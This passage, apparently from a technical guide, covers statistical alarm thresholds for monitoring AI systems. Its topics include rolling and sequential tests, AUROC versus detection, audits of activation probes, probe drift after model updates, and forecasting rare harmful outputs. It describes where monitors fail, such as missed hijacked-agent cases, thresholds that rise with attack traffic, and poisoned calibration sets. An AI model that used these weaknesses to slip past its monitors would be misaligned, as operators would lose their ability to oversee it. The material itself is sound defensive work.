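If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range. Above 1, no score can raise an alarm, so the threshold falls. Below 0, every score raises one, so it rises. The alarm rate over T units therefore differs from a by at most

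(1 + h) / (hT)

With h = 0.05, the number of alarms is always within 21 of the target, however the distribution of scores changes. For example, a million units raise between 979 and 1,021 alarms.

Unfortunately, the guarantee also holds while risk is rising. Suppose the threshold starts near 0.30 and ends near 0.90 because attackers have taken over most of the traffic. By the equation above, this adds 0.60/0.05 = 12 alarms, so a month at a million units a day produces about 30,012 alarms instead of the target 30,000. The alarm rate would be equally steady if the scores were random numbers, so the guarantee is no evidence that the alarms detect attacks.

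The threshold itself is much more informative than the number of alarms. An operator who uses this method should plot q(t) and set a limit on it, since a threshold that has tripled is a clear sign of change even if the number of alarms is normal. Timans and colleagues make a related point about the version for losses, whose threshold accumulates the differences between observed and acceptable loss. The tracking rule uses these differences to adjust the threshold, while a statistical test would treat them as evidence and raise an alarm once there was enough of it.

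### Testing the risk itself

All the methods so far can mistake harmless drift for danger, because they use only scores. A test on labelled cases avoids this. The operator draws a random sample from all traffic, including units with low scores, and has people decide which units were harmful. Let z(t) be 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one, and let ε be the highest acceptable share of harmful units. The test starts with M = 1 and multiplies it after each labelled case by

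1 + λ(z(t) − ε)

The number λ, between 0 and 1/ε, determines how strongly each case counts, and the operator must choose it before seeing the label.

This is equivalent to a series of bets that the risk is too high. While the true risk is at most ε, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected value of M is at most 1 at any time. This is still true if the bettor stops as soon as M reaches 1/δ, so the chance of M ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality. With δ = 5%, an alarm set at M ≥ 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, no matter how long the test runs or how often the operator checks it.

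If ε = 1% and the true share of harmful cases is 3%, the most efficient choice of λ is 2.02. With these values of ε and λ, a harmful case triples M and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.98. If M starts at 1, one harmful case raises it to 3, and ten harmless ones then lower it to 2.4. Two more harmful cases in a row raise it to 7.3 and then 22, which triggers an alarm.

On average, the test needs about 230 labelled cases to reach 20 if the risk has risen to 3%, and about 1,500 if it has risen to only 2%. At 100 labels a day, the delay is about two to fifteen days. The test is far too slow to stop an attack in progress, but it can detect a gradual rise that a rolling maximum has missed by rising with the scores.

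The delay is longer if the system has worked well for a long time. After 1,000 cases at exactly 1% risk, M is typically around 0.0001, and a rise to 3% then takes about 930 cases to detect instead of 230. Timans and colleagues give a general bound on the delay that also increases with the time before the change. They reduce the problem by adjusting λ to past results, so that λ is zero while the average loss is below ε and grows as the average rises further above ε.

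Another remedy is to reset M to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as CUSUM does with its sum. This gives up the limit on false alarms over all time, but an alarm level of A still guarantees an average of at least A labelled cases between false alarms. With A = 10,000 and 100 labels a day, false alarms are at least 100 days apart on average, and the test detects a rise to 3% in about a week.

#### What the tests detected

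Timans and colleagues compared their betting test with the obvious alternative of raising an alarm when the average loss in a recent window exceeds ε. They allowed a 10% error rate and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and tested about a hundred decision thresholds in 50 trials each. The table gives average delays in labelled cases.

| Setting | Delay with the plain average | Thresholds with too many false alarms, plain average | Delay with the betting test |
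|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a growing share of outliers | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite images from later years | 137 | 3% | 239 |
| A ship's turbine wearing out | 146 | 9% | 394 |

The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these settings. It was about 1.7 to 4.5 times slower than the plain average, but this comparison overstates the plain average's speed because it counts an alarm before the real change as a negative delay.

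The choice is less clear when labels are plentiful. With 50 labelled images per step in the first setting, the plain average had a delay of 74 steps, versus 131 for the betting test, and kept false alarms within the allowed rate at every threshold. The betting test used about 6,550 labels over those 131 steps, compared with 349 when labels arrived one at a time.

The guarantee applies to each test separately. An operator who runs twenty tests at δ = 5%, perhaps one per product, could see one false alarm on average. The experiments assume that each label arrives before the next case, but human reviews can take days. Adding automatic labels, as Zhang and colleagues do, can shorten that wait.

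#### Alarms during an agent's task

*ToolChain-CRC* applies the same kind of test within a single agent task. After each search or tool call, it updates M with the amount by which the observed risk exceeds the target, and it stops the agent or calls a person when M reaches 1/δ. The proof requires that M not tend to grow while risk is acceptable. That is hard to ensure during a live task, because only risk scores are available then and the reliable labels come from later audits. If the scores are too high, the test can raise more false alarms than δ allows.

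The main published results concern a separate rule for accepting or rejecting completed tasks. In a simulation where retrieval and tools became less reliable, the target was for at most 8% of tasks to be both accepted and faulty. With a rule that looked only at the final answer, 10.4% of tasks were accepted and faulty, and the system intervened in 57%. Scoring the whole task against a fixed threshold reduced accepted faults to 1.3% of tasks, with intervention in 64%. The full method, which also adapts to drift, reduced them to 0.6%, with intervention in 68%. The rules with fewer accepted faults therefore also intervened more, and a system can always reduce accepted faults by accepting fewer tasks. Most of the improvement came from scoring the whole task, and adapting to drift added little.

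#### Estimated errors instead of labels

Sandoval and Topcu monitor their probes' estimates of how often the classifier is wrong, so they need labels only after an alarm. They test "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately because changes in the other direction can otherwise hide an increase in missed attacks.

In the main test, the classifier Llama Guard 3 processed 2,000 ordinary items before attacks began. The share of attacks then rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor detected the attacks in all ten runs for each of the ten attack types, and the median share of attacks at the first alarm was 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 items had arrived since the start of the rise, including roughly 420 attacks. An alarm at that point can reveal a growing campaign, but it comes too late to prevent harm from the first few hundred attacks.

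The monitor also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs without attacks, or 16%, within the 30% that Sandoval and Topcu had allowed. A simpler monitor, which compared the distribution of recent scores with a reference, also detected every attack. Its median detection came slightly later, at 13.4%, but it raised no false alarms in the 90 runs without attacks. Operators who already store a frozen reference therefore have good reason to try the simpler monitor first.

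Neither monitor measures harm directly. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the classifier can become less accurate without the counts they monitor changing, so an operator needs a few labels from randomly sampled traffic even in weeks without an alarm.

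## Testing the threshold before and after it goes live

The false alarm rates derived so far depend on assumptions about the traffic and on code that applies the rule correctly. An operator can test both on stored data before launch. The tests have to continue after launch because users, attacks and models keep changing.

### Before launch

The operator first divides the stored data into three parts, one each for training the scoring model, setting the threshold and testing. All data from one independent unit, such as every attempt at the same agent task, must go into the same part. Otherwise the test includes cases that the model has already seen. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found this problem in one public test set, where 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the training data.

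Next, the operator fixes the scoring model and the rule for combining raw scores before computing the threshold from the harmless calibration units. The test data can be used only once. If someone adjusts the threshold after seeing the test results, those data have become calibration data, and a fair test needs new data.

For a rolling threshold, the operator should also replay past traffic by running the complete rule over stored scores in their original order. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n scores, N comparisons should give about Nk/(n + 1) alarms. It also helps to replay the same scores in random order. Shuffling makes the scores exchangeable, so a count far from Nk/(n + 1) in that replay points to a programming error or ties. If the shuffled replay gives the expected count but the original order gives many more alarms, the likely cause is drift or clustering.

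A replay can also measure detection. The operator inserts scores from known harmful units, such as past incidents and simulated attacks, at many points in the stored traffic and records the share that raise an alarm. The operator must remove each inserted score after comparing it with the threshold, because leaving it in the window would raise the threshold for the next one.

### What AUROC measures

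Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful unit scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every harmful unit outscores every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while an alarm uses only one, usually set so high that few harmless units exceed it. Suppose 5% of harmless units score above every attack and the other 95% score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold with a false alarm rate below 5% misses every attack. Now suppose half the attacks score above every harmless unit and the other half score like harmless units. The AUROC is 0.75, but a threshold can catch half the attacks with no false alarms. An operator should ask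 for the detection rate at the false alarm rate the service can tolerate.

### An audit of four monitors

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows how far apart the two measures can be. It covers activation probes on four tasks:

- recognising requests where much is at stake, in a dataset called Models Under Pressure
- predicting whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, in a dataset called LASR
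- predicting whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output, in the AgentDojo benchmark
- predicting whether a browser agent will fail its task, in ST-WebAgentBench

The audit allows a false alarm budget of 5% or 10%. It ranks the harmless calibration units by their highest score, then uses the Beta bound described earlier to pick the lowest threshold that stays within the budget with 95% confidence. The first two rows of the table are for monitors that combine a probe with text features, and the other two are for the probe alone. False alarm rates on the test data are in brackets.

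| Task | Calibration units | AUROC | Detected, 5% budget | Detected, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Hijacked agent | 100 | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| Browser agent | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

None of the monitors reached the audit's target of 80% detection at both budgets. On high-stakes requests, though, adding a probe to a text-based monitor raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%. The reasons for the shortfall and the remedies differ between tasks.

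#### Too few calibration units

The browser agent had too few harmless calibration units for even the 10% budget, so the audit was right not to set a threshold. The shortage was not apparent from the AUROC, which was a respectable 0.874.

A milder shortage of calibration units probably affected the monitor for high-stakes requests. With 69 units, a 5% false alarm budget permits only the highest score as a threshold, which gives an average false alarm rate of 1 in 70, or 1.4%. The threshold was therefore stricter than the budget required, and more calibration units might have let the monitor catch some of the 36% of high-stakes requests it missed.

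#### Poor separation

The refusal monitor had enough calibration units, but too many of the requests the model went on to refuse scored no higher than ordinary ones. The audit also tried a less cautious threshold for the probe alone, without the margin for sampling error, but at the 5% budget it still caught only 75% of the refused requests. More calibration data won't fix this, so the operator needs a better score.

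Training the probe specifically for low false alarm rates can improve the risk score. In an exploratory test on refusals, this raised detection at the 10% budget from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms, but lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, so someone choosing by AUROC would have rejected the better alarm. However, the audit tried this after the test results were known, and a similar version for the 5% budget cut detection from 72% to 57%.

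#### Changed conditions

For the hijacked agent, the threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate within 10% was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, with a certified upper limit of 8.9% on that rate. On new tasks, it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If nothing had changed between calibration and testing, the expected number would have been 3.7, and the probability of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. Even if the threshold's false alarm rate had been exactly 10%, the probability of 14 or more would have been only 1.6%.

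The model and code stayed the same throughout, but the users' tasks changed. The audit does not establish what about the new tasks raised the scores. Collecting more calibration units from the old tasks would not have helped, because they would only have described the old conditions more precisely.

The gap between AUROC and detection was widest on the same task. A version of the probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but with a threshold set for the 5% budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker.

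An overall rate can also hide differences between groups of tasks. At the 5% budget, the text-based monitor for hijacked agents had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall, but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack.

#### How far the audit can be trusted

The test sets are small. With 75 harmless cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 18.7% false alarm rate runs from 10.6% to 29.3%, and the 38 harmful cases fall just short of the audit's preset minimum of 40. Earlier results for the high-stakes and refusal datasets were already known, so only the two agent tests were planned beforehand. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the hijacking test used one kind of attack.

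The results for the hijacked agent also depend on what counts as one case. The audit treats ten attempts at a task as one case, which gives every case ten chances to raise an alarm. When only the first attempt counts and the threshold is recalculated, the text-based monitor catches 5 of 14 cases at the 5% budget instead of 2 of 38.

The four tasks show that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still have any of the three problems. The tasks are not a random sample of monitors, so they can't show how often such monitors fail in practice.

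### One threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues had more success with a simple threshold, under conditions that suited it better. They set it so that the expected share of safe sequences that raise an alarm stays within a limit ε. If m of n safe calibration sequences would raise an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With n = 999 and ε = 5%, m can be at most 49, which puts the threshold at the 50th-highest risk score. This is the same k/(n + 1) rule, applied to a fixed set of reference scores. A stricter version adds a margin so that the limit holds with high probability, not only on average.

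They compared this with *e-valuator*, a sequential test that uses the whole history of scores. At each step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed sequence than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when that ratio passes a limit. One version takes the limit from probability theory, and the other estimates it from extra calibration data.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved math problems step by step while another model scored each step. The single threshold raised its alarms sooner but caught fewer wrong solutions. The version of e-valuator with the theoretical limit caught the most errors when the permitted false alarm rate was low, but with Mistral it exceeded that rate at both 5% and 10%. The other version caught about as many errors as the stricter single threshold.

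The sequential test with the estimated limit caught the most harmful conversations in the red-teaming data, where testers had tried to provoke harmful replies. The single threshold caught the most in FineHarm, a dataset of one-turn exchanges, and was faster on both datasets.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. With a classifier trained on similar data, the monitors caught nearly every harmful reply in FineHarm, whereas with Llama Guard they caught fewer than 80% in the red-teaming data. On mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the step scores with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%.

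The single threshold kept the false alarm rate within the guaranteed limit in all of these tests. Its calibration and test sequences came from the same datasets, so the main assumption behind the guarantee was close to true. In the hijacking test, by contrast, the threshold was applied to tasks it had not been calibrated on. Schirmer and colleagues also permitted false alarm rates of 5% or more, so their results provide little evidence about a service that can tolerate only 0.1%, where the threshold depends on the few highest harmless scores.

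An operator who has enough known attacks can reverse the method by setting the threshold from unsafe calibration sequences. This limits the share of attacks missed but not the false alarm rate. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on mathematics, a low limit on missed errors led to a high false alarm rate.

### Repeating the test after a model update

Model updates are the most predictable change in conditions, and AUROC is a poor guide to their effects. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its 1% threshold unchanged while they replaced the model underneath, running 18 tests across 16 public model updates. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in any of the tests.

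This can happen because AUROC depends only on how harmful and harmless scores rank against each other. If an update raises all scores equally, the ranking stays the same but more harmless scores cross the old threshold. For normally distributed scores, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases a 1% false alarm rate to 15%.

Updates can damage the ranking as well. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two models after various updates. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of tests after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision. It fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning, depending on the kind. Duan recommends retesting probes after every fine-tuning.

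Duan also restored the ranking by using unlabelled text to map the new model's activations back to the old model's. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in one set of tests. But the threshold can still be wrong after the ranking is repaired. When Shire and Kim tried two mappings of this kind, the false alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in 13 of 27 tests with one mapping and in all 27 with the other.

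Recalculating the threshold was simpler and worked better for false alarms. Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the new model and recalculated the threshold from those scores, which brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine tests of their first series. This method needs no new labels, but the stored set must be free of harmful prompts. When the highest-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the set, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The operator should therefore control who can add to the set.

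### Judging a count of alarms

Once the monitor is running, the operator can compare the number of false alarms with the number promised. If N harmless units are independent and each has a probability p of raising an alarm, the number of false alarms follows the *binomial distribution*. The probability of exactly j false alarms is

N! / (j! (N − j)!) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j)

Adding this up for all values from j upwards gives the probability of seeing at least j false alarms by chance. If that probability is very small, something has probably changed.

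Bank supervisors have used this test since the 1990s under rules from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. A bank's estimate of value at risk should be too low on 1% of trading days, so a year of 250 trading days should have 2.5 of these exceptions on average. Supervisors have to decide how many exceptions are enough to reject the bank's model. The table uses probabilities from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

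| Reject the model at | Correct model rejected | Model with 2% exceptions accepted | Model with 3% exceptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

A single cut-off would reject too many good models if it were low and accept too many bad ones if it were high, so the Committee uses three zones. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the amber zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. The amber zone begins at the smallest number of exceptions for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and the red zone begins where this chance reaches 99.99%.

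A factor in the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.5 in the green zone to between 1.70 and 1.92 in the amber zone, and to 2.00 in the red zone. According to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), an amber result can come from a good model or a bad one, but the bank has to prove that its model is sound. A red result leads almost automatically to the higher requirement.

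#### Zones for an AI monitor

Under the same definitions, if a service handles 10,000 harmless units a day with a promised false alarm rate of 0.1%, or ten false alarms a day, amber begins at 15 and red at 24. A monitor that meets this rate has an amber or red day about once in twelve days, and a red day about once in 8,000. If the real false alarm rate doubles, about 90% of days are at least amber and 21% are red. An amber day is a reason to look at the alarms more closely, and a red day justifies immediate action.

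These limits hold only if the operator knows the threshold's true false alarm rate. If the operator freezes the threshold at the tenth-highest of 9,999 calibration scores, the rate is ten a day only on average, so the first day's count varies more. Amber then begins at 18 and red at 33.

If scores are independent, a rolling threshold's counts vary less than the binomial distribution predicts, so these limits are looser than necessary. The zones also can't reveal a lasting rise in scores once the rolling threshold has adapted to it, so the operator should apply them to a frozen threshold as well.

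#### What to do with the count

A high count can have several causes. Under the 1996 framework, banks should sort exceptions by cause, such as wrong data, an imprecise model, bad luck or trades made during the day. An AI operator can do the same and add real attacks to the list. If reviewers find that the extra alarms are attacks, the threshold is working.

Under the framework, ten exceptions from one market upheaval may also call for a different response than ten unrelated ones. Similarly, many alarms from a single user or software update count as one event. The binomial test treats these alarms as independent, so it overstates how unlikely they are.

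The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* has two more rules worth copying. Banks must document and explain every exception, and a day when the loss or the risk estimate is missing counts as an exception. An AI service that likewise counts unscored units as alarms can't improve its record by failing to score them.

### Testing a quiet monitor

The Basel zones have no lower limit, because a correct model has an 8.1% chance of no exceptions in a year. The service that expects ten false alarms a day has about a one in 22,000 chance of a day without any, so such a day almost certainly means that something is broken. An operator with 200 agent tasks a day who expects one false alarm a week learns much less from a week without alarms, since 37% of weeks have none even when everything works.

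An absence of alarms may mean that there were no attacks, that the monitor stopped receiving scores, or that the attacks scored too low. The operator can't tell which from harmless traffic, so the monitor needs a regular supply of test cases that should raise an alarm.

Suppose the monitor caught 80% of a varied set of test cases before launch, and the operator now inserts 20 similar cases a day. If the operator gets a warning whenever the monitor catches 12 or fewer, there will be a false warning on about 3% of days while detection stays at 80%. If detection has dropped to 50%, the warning will come on 87% of days. Showing with 95% confidence that detection is at least 90% takes 29 independent test cases with no misses.

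Shire and Kim deliberately built updates that weakened the detection of one category of harm. In three of five trials with one category, detection fell, but the AUROC and the estimated false alarm rate did not reveal the loss. Scoring a separate set of labelled harmful prompts from every category revealed it each time. They added this check after seeing the other results, so it still needs an independent test.

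Some precautions keep the test cases from interfering with the service:

- Test cases should take the same route as real traffic, from the first score to the reviewer's screen, but without access to tools that could do real damage.
- Their scores must stay out of the rolling window, as in a replay, and out of the count of false alarms.
- The set should cover every category of harm that the monitor is supposed to detect, and somebody has to add new attacks as they appear.

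Even a good set of test cases covers only attacks that somebody has thought of, so a monitor that catches all of them may still miss a new one.

### Who acts on an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or an automatic rule responds to it. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for AI systems that look for bleeding in the brain, designed around the radiologist who receives its warnings. Five other models examine the same scan, and the share that agree with the main one indicates how far to trust its answer. The radiologist sees this share while reading the scan and can go ahead, look more closely or ask for a second opinion.

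Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 examinations. When the main model reported bleeding, the monitor's warnings improved accuracy regardless of how common bleeding was. When the main model reported no bleeding and bleeding was rare, false alarms often outweighed the benefit.

Rare attacks cause the same problem. Suppose one unit in 1,000 is an attack, and the monitor catches 64% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 units, it catches 64 attacks and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 79 is real. A reviewer who has to stop work for each alarm will soon pay less attention. When so few alarms are real, the first response should be automatic, such as a check by a second classifier that uses more compute.

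Fang and colleagues also propose sharing responsibility beyond the hospital. They want vendors to make monitoring possible as a condition of deployment, and suggest that a professional body such as the American College of Radiology could oversee it. Their study did not test this policy proposal.

A similar division makes sense for an AI service. An alarm about one unit should go to a reviewer who can see the whole unit and has the authority to stop it. An amber count or a series of missed test cases should go to the engineers who maintain the monitor, because no single unit will explain the problem. A red count should go to someone who can restrict the service. As with the banks, the restriction should stay in place until the engineers show that the monitor is sound.

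## What a recent maximum says about safety

Operators can use the highest recent score as the alarm threshold, or as an estimate of current risk to compare with a fixed tolerance. When it is the threshold, a higher maximum means fewer alarms, because a new score has to exceed it to raise one. When it is an estimate of risk, a higher maximum calls for more caution instead.

Suppose the highest score in the window is 0.31, the tolerance is 0.20 and a new unit scores 0.25. The rolling threshold raises no alarm, because 0.25 is below 0.31. An operator who treats the maximum as an estimate of risk has been on alert since the 0.31 arrived, because it exceeds the tolerance, and stays on alert until every score above 0.20 has left the window.

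Lengthening the window makes false alarms from a rolling threshold rarer, but it also keeps an estimate high for longer. If 0.1% of harmless scores exceed the tolerance and scores are independent, the highest of 100 scores exceeds it about 10% of the time, the highest of 1,000 about 63% of the time, and the highest of 10,000 almost always. An operator who wants both a threshold and an estimate therefore needs a separate window for each.

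An estimate also depends on the size of the scores, while a rolling threshold uses only their order. If a new judge reported the square of every old score, the maximum of 0.31 would become 0.096, and the estimate would drop below the tolerance although the system had not changed. A tolerance of 0.20 makes sense only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 20% of the units that score 0.20 are harmful.

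Even if the scores are calibrated, the maximum describes only the most suspect unit. If 1,000 units in a window each score 0.01, the maximum is far below the tolerance, but the scores imply about ten harmful units. The operator should add up the scores to estimate the total risk.

### From quiet scores to harm

Suppose 10,000 independent units in a row score at or below a level that the operator fixed in advance. By the earlier 3/n bound, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of all units score above that level, as long as conditions stay the same. This limits how often scores exceed the level, but not how often harm occurs, because a harmful unit can score low.

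The missing quantity is the monitor's *miss rate*, the share of harmful units that score at or below the level. If a share h of all units is harmful, at least h × (1 − miss rate) of all units score above the level. That amount can't exceed 0.03%, so

h ≤ 0.03% / (1 − miss rate)

| Miss rate | Most harmful units per million after 10,000 quiet scores |
|---|---|
| 0% | 300 |
| 20% | 370 |
| 90% | 3,000 |
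| 99% | 30,000 |
| 100% | no limit |

Ten times as many quiet scores would lower each limit tenfold, but a miss rate of 99% instead of 90% would cancel that gain. In the audit *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor for hijacked agents missed 36 of 38 cases at its stricter threshold. With that monitor, 10,000 quiet scores are compatible with about 5,700 harmful units per million.

An operator has to estimate the miss rate from test cases, which adds a second source of uncertainty. If the monitor caught 24 of 30 independent test attacks, its detection rate is at least 64% with 95% confidence, and the limit becomes about 470 harmful units per million. Each of the two bounds can fail 5% of the time, so the combined limit holds with 90% confidence. This limit applies only to attacks that resemble the test cases.

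Harmful units differ in how much damage they do. *CENTRY* defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, which weights the damage of each outcome by its probability. If 300 harmful units each cause $10 of damage, the total is $3,000. A single unauthorised transfer of $1 million does over 300 times as much damage, but its risk score may be no higher than any of theirs.

#### Asking the same question again

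A low risk score describes only the reply the model happened to give. Most chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much risk goes undetected when only one reply is checked. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first took one reply per request, with the model choosing the most likely word at each step, and then drew 10,000 random replies per request.

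With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

These shares may be too high, because an automatic judge decided which replies were harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests will have at least one false flag after 10,000 replies each. Taking the maximum over many replies makes it more likely to reflect a rare mistake by the judge, as well as one by the model.

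Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut. They shift the model's internal activations towards harmful answers, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The results matched the 10,000-reply estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

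### Forecasting a higher maximum

Even if conditions don't change, the highest past score tends to be lower than the highest future one. As calculated earlier, the probability that m new scores all stay at or below the maximum of the last n is n/(n + m). This problem is extreme for evaluations before launch, because they may cover a thousand requests while the service will receive billions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how much higher the maximum will go. Their score for a request is its *elicitation probability*, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability p to

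ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and take the ten highest values. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. On this scale, extreme value theory suggests that the logarithm of S is close to a straight line for high scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

After fitting a and b to the ten points, they extend the line. The score that one request in N exceeds is

ψ = −(ln N + b) / a

The paper prints this last formula with the sign of b reversed, which matters to anyone who copies it into code.

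Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. On the line through these two points, each tenfold increase in requests divides −ln p by 1.5, so one request in 10,000 should exceed 4.6% and one in 100,000 should exceed 13%. An evaluation of 1,000 requests in which hardly any exceeded 1% would therefore predict that 100,000 requests include one that succeeds about one time in eight.

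The method resembles the generalised Pareto fits described earlier, except that it fixes the shape parameter at zero on the ψ scale. This makes the forecast less variable, but the forecast cannot capture a tail that curves on that scale.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four versions of Claude, they fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

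The average error was still 1.7 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the values of ψ had an average error of 2.4. The straight line's forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be calculated without sampling, but real harmful answers take many forms. A smaller test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

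The longest forecasts were for about 1,000 times as many requests as the evaluation used. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of requests takes only a little more extrapolation, but they could not check this because measuring the true value would be too expensive. They also drew the evaluation and deployment requests from the same source, so their accuracy figures do not cover attackers who change their methods.

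They suggest using the same line for monitoring. The highest elicitation probability so far would indicate how close the model is to the unwanted behaviour, and the line would show how long the service can continue before the risk becomes too high. In the example above, the line reaches 5% at about 11,500 requests, or 17 minutes of traffic for a service that receives a million requests a day. An ordinary monitor cannot provide elicitation probabilities, because it scores the reply the model gave rather than the chance of a harmful reply.

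#### Where the line is too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user messages from WildChat labeled "toxic". Their score was based on the probability that the model begins its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one illustration, which they chose because its error was large, they fitted the line to 250 messages and forecast the highest score among 2,050 more. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though it covered fewer than ten times as many messages as the evaluation.

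They trace the error to three sources. Random variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the tail bends upward from the line, the forecast is too low. The third source is a rare kind of request that is missing from the evaluation set. If one request in 10,000 is especially dangerous, a set of 1,000 contains none of them 90% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. The line is then fitted only to ordinary requests, so fitting a better curve to the same points would not help.

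Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part for fitting and a large part that stands in for deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. To keep the model from becoming riskier, they let the training change a score only by lowering it. The squared error on new inputs fell by a factor of 14 in a simulated grid world and by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model must keep a password secret. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a median factor of 3.3. An operator who rents a model from another company usually can't train it this way.

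### Taking the maximum over theories

A plausible explanation of the data can imply a kind of harm that has left no trace in the scores. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore take a maximum over explanations. They compare the explanations to the theories held by different members of a committee. If one member is right but nobody knows which, the highest harm probability that any member gives is a safe upper limit.

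In the formal version, each theory has a *prior* probability before any data arrive and a *posterior* probability afterwards, which is higher for theories that predicted the data well. The method keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. The conservative estimate for an action is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories assigns to it. A *guardrail*, an automatic check on proposed actions, rejects the action if this estimate exceeds a limit C.

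The table shows five invented theories and the probability of harm that each gives for one action.

| Theory | Posterior | Fraction of running total | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 30% | 0.38 | 2% |
| C | 15% | 0.16 | 10% |
| D | 4% | 0.04 | 40% |
| E | 1% | 0.01 | 90% |

With α = 0.1, the method keeps A, B and C, and the estimate is 10%. With α = 0.03, it also keeps D, and the estimate rises to 40%. With α = 0.5, it keeps only A, and the estimate is 1%, which is lower than the posterior-weighted average of all five theories (5.1%). A maximum over too few theories can therefore be less cautious than an average.

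#### The guarantee and what it assumes

The estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, for every action and at every step, with probability at least

1 − α / P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the prior probability of the theory that is actually correct.

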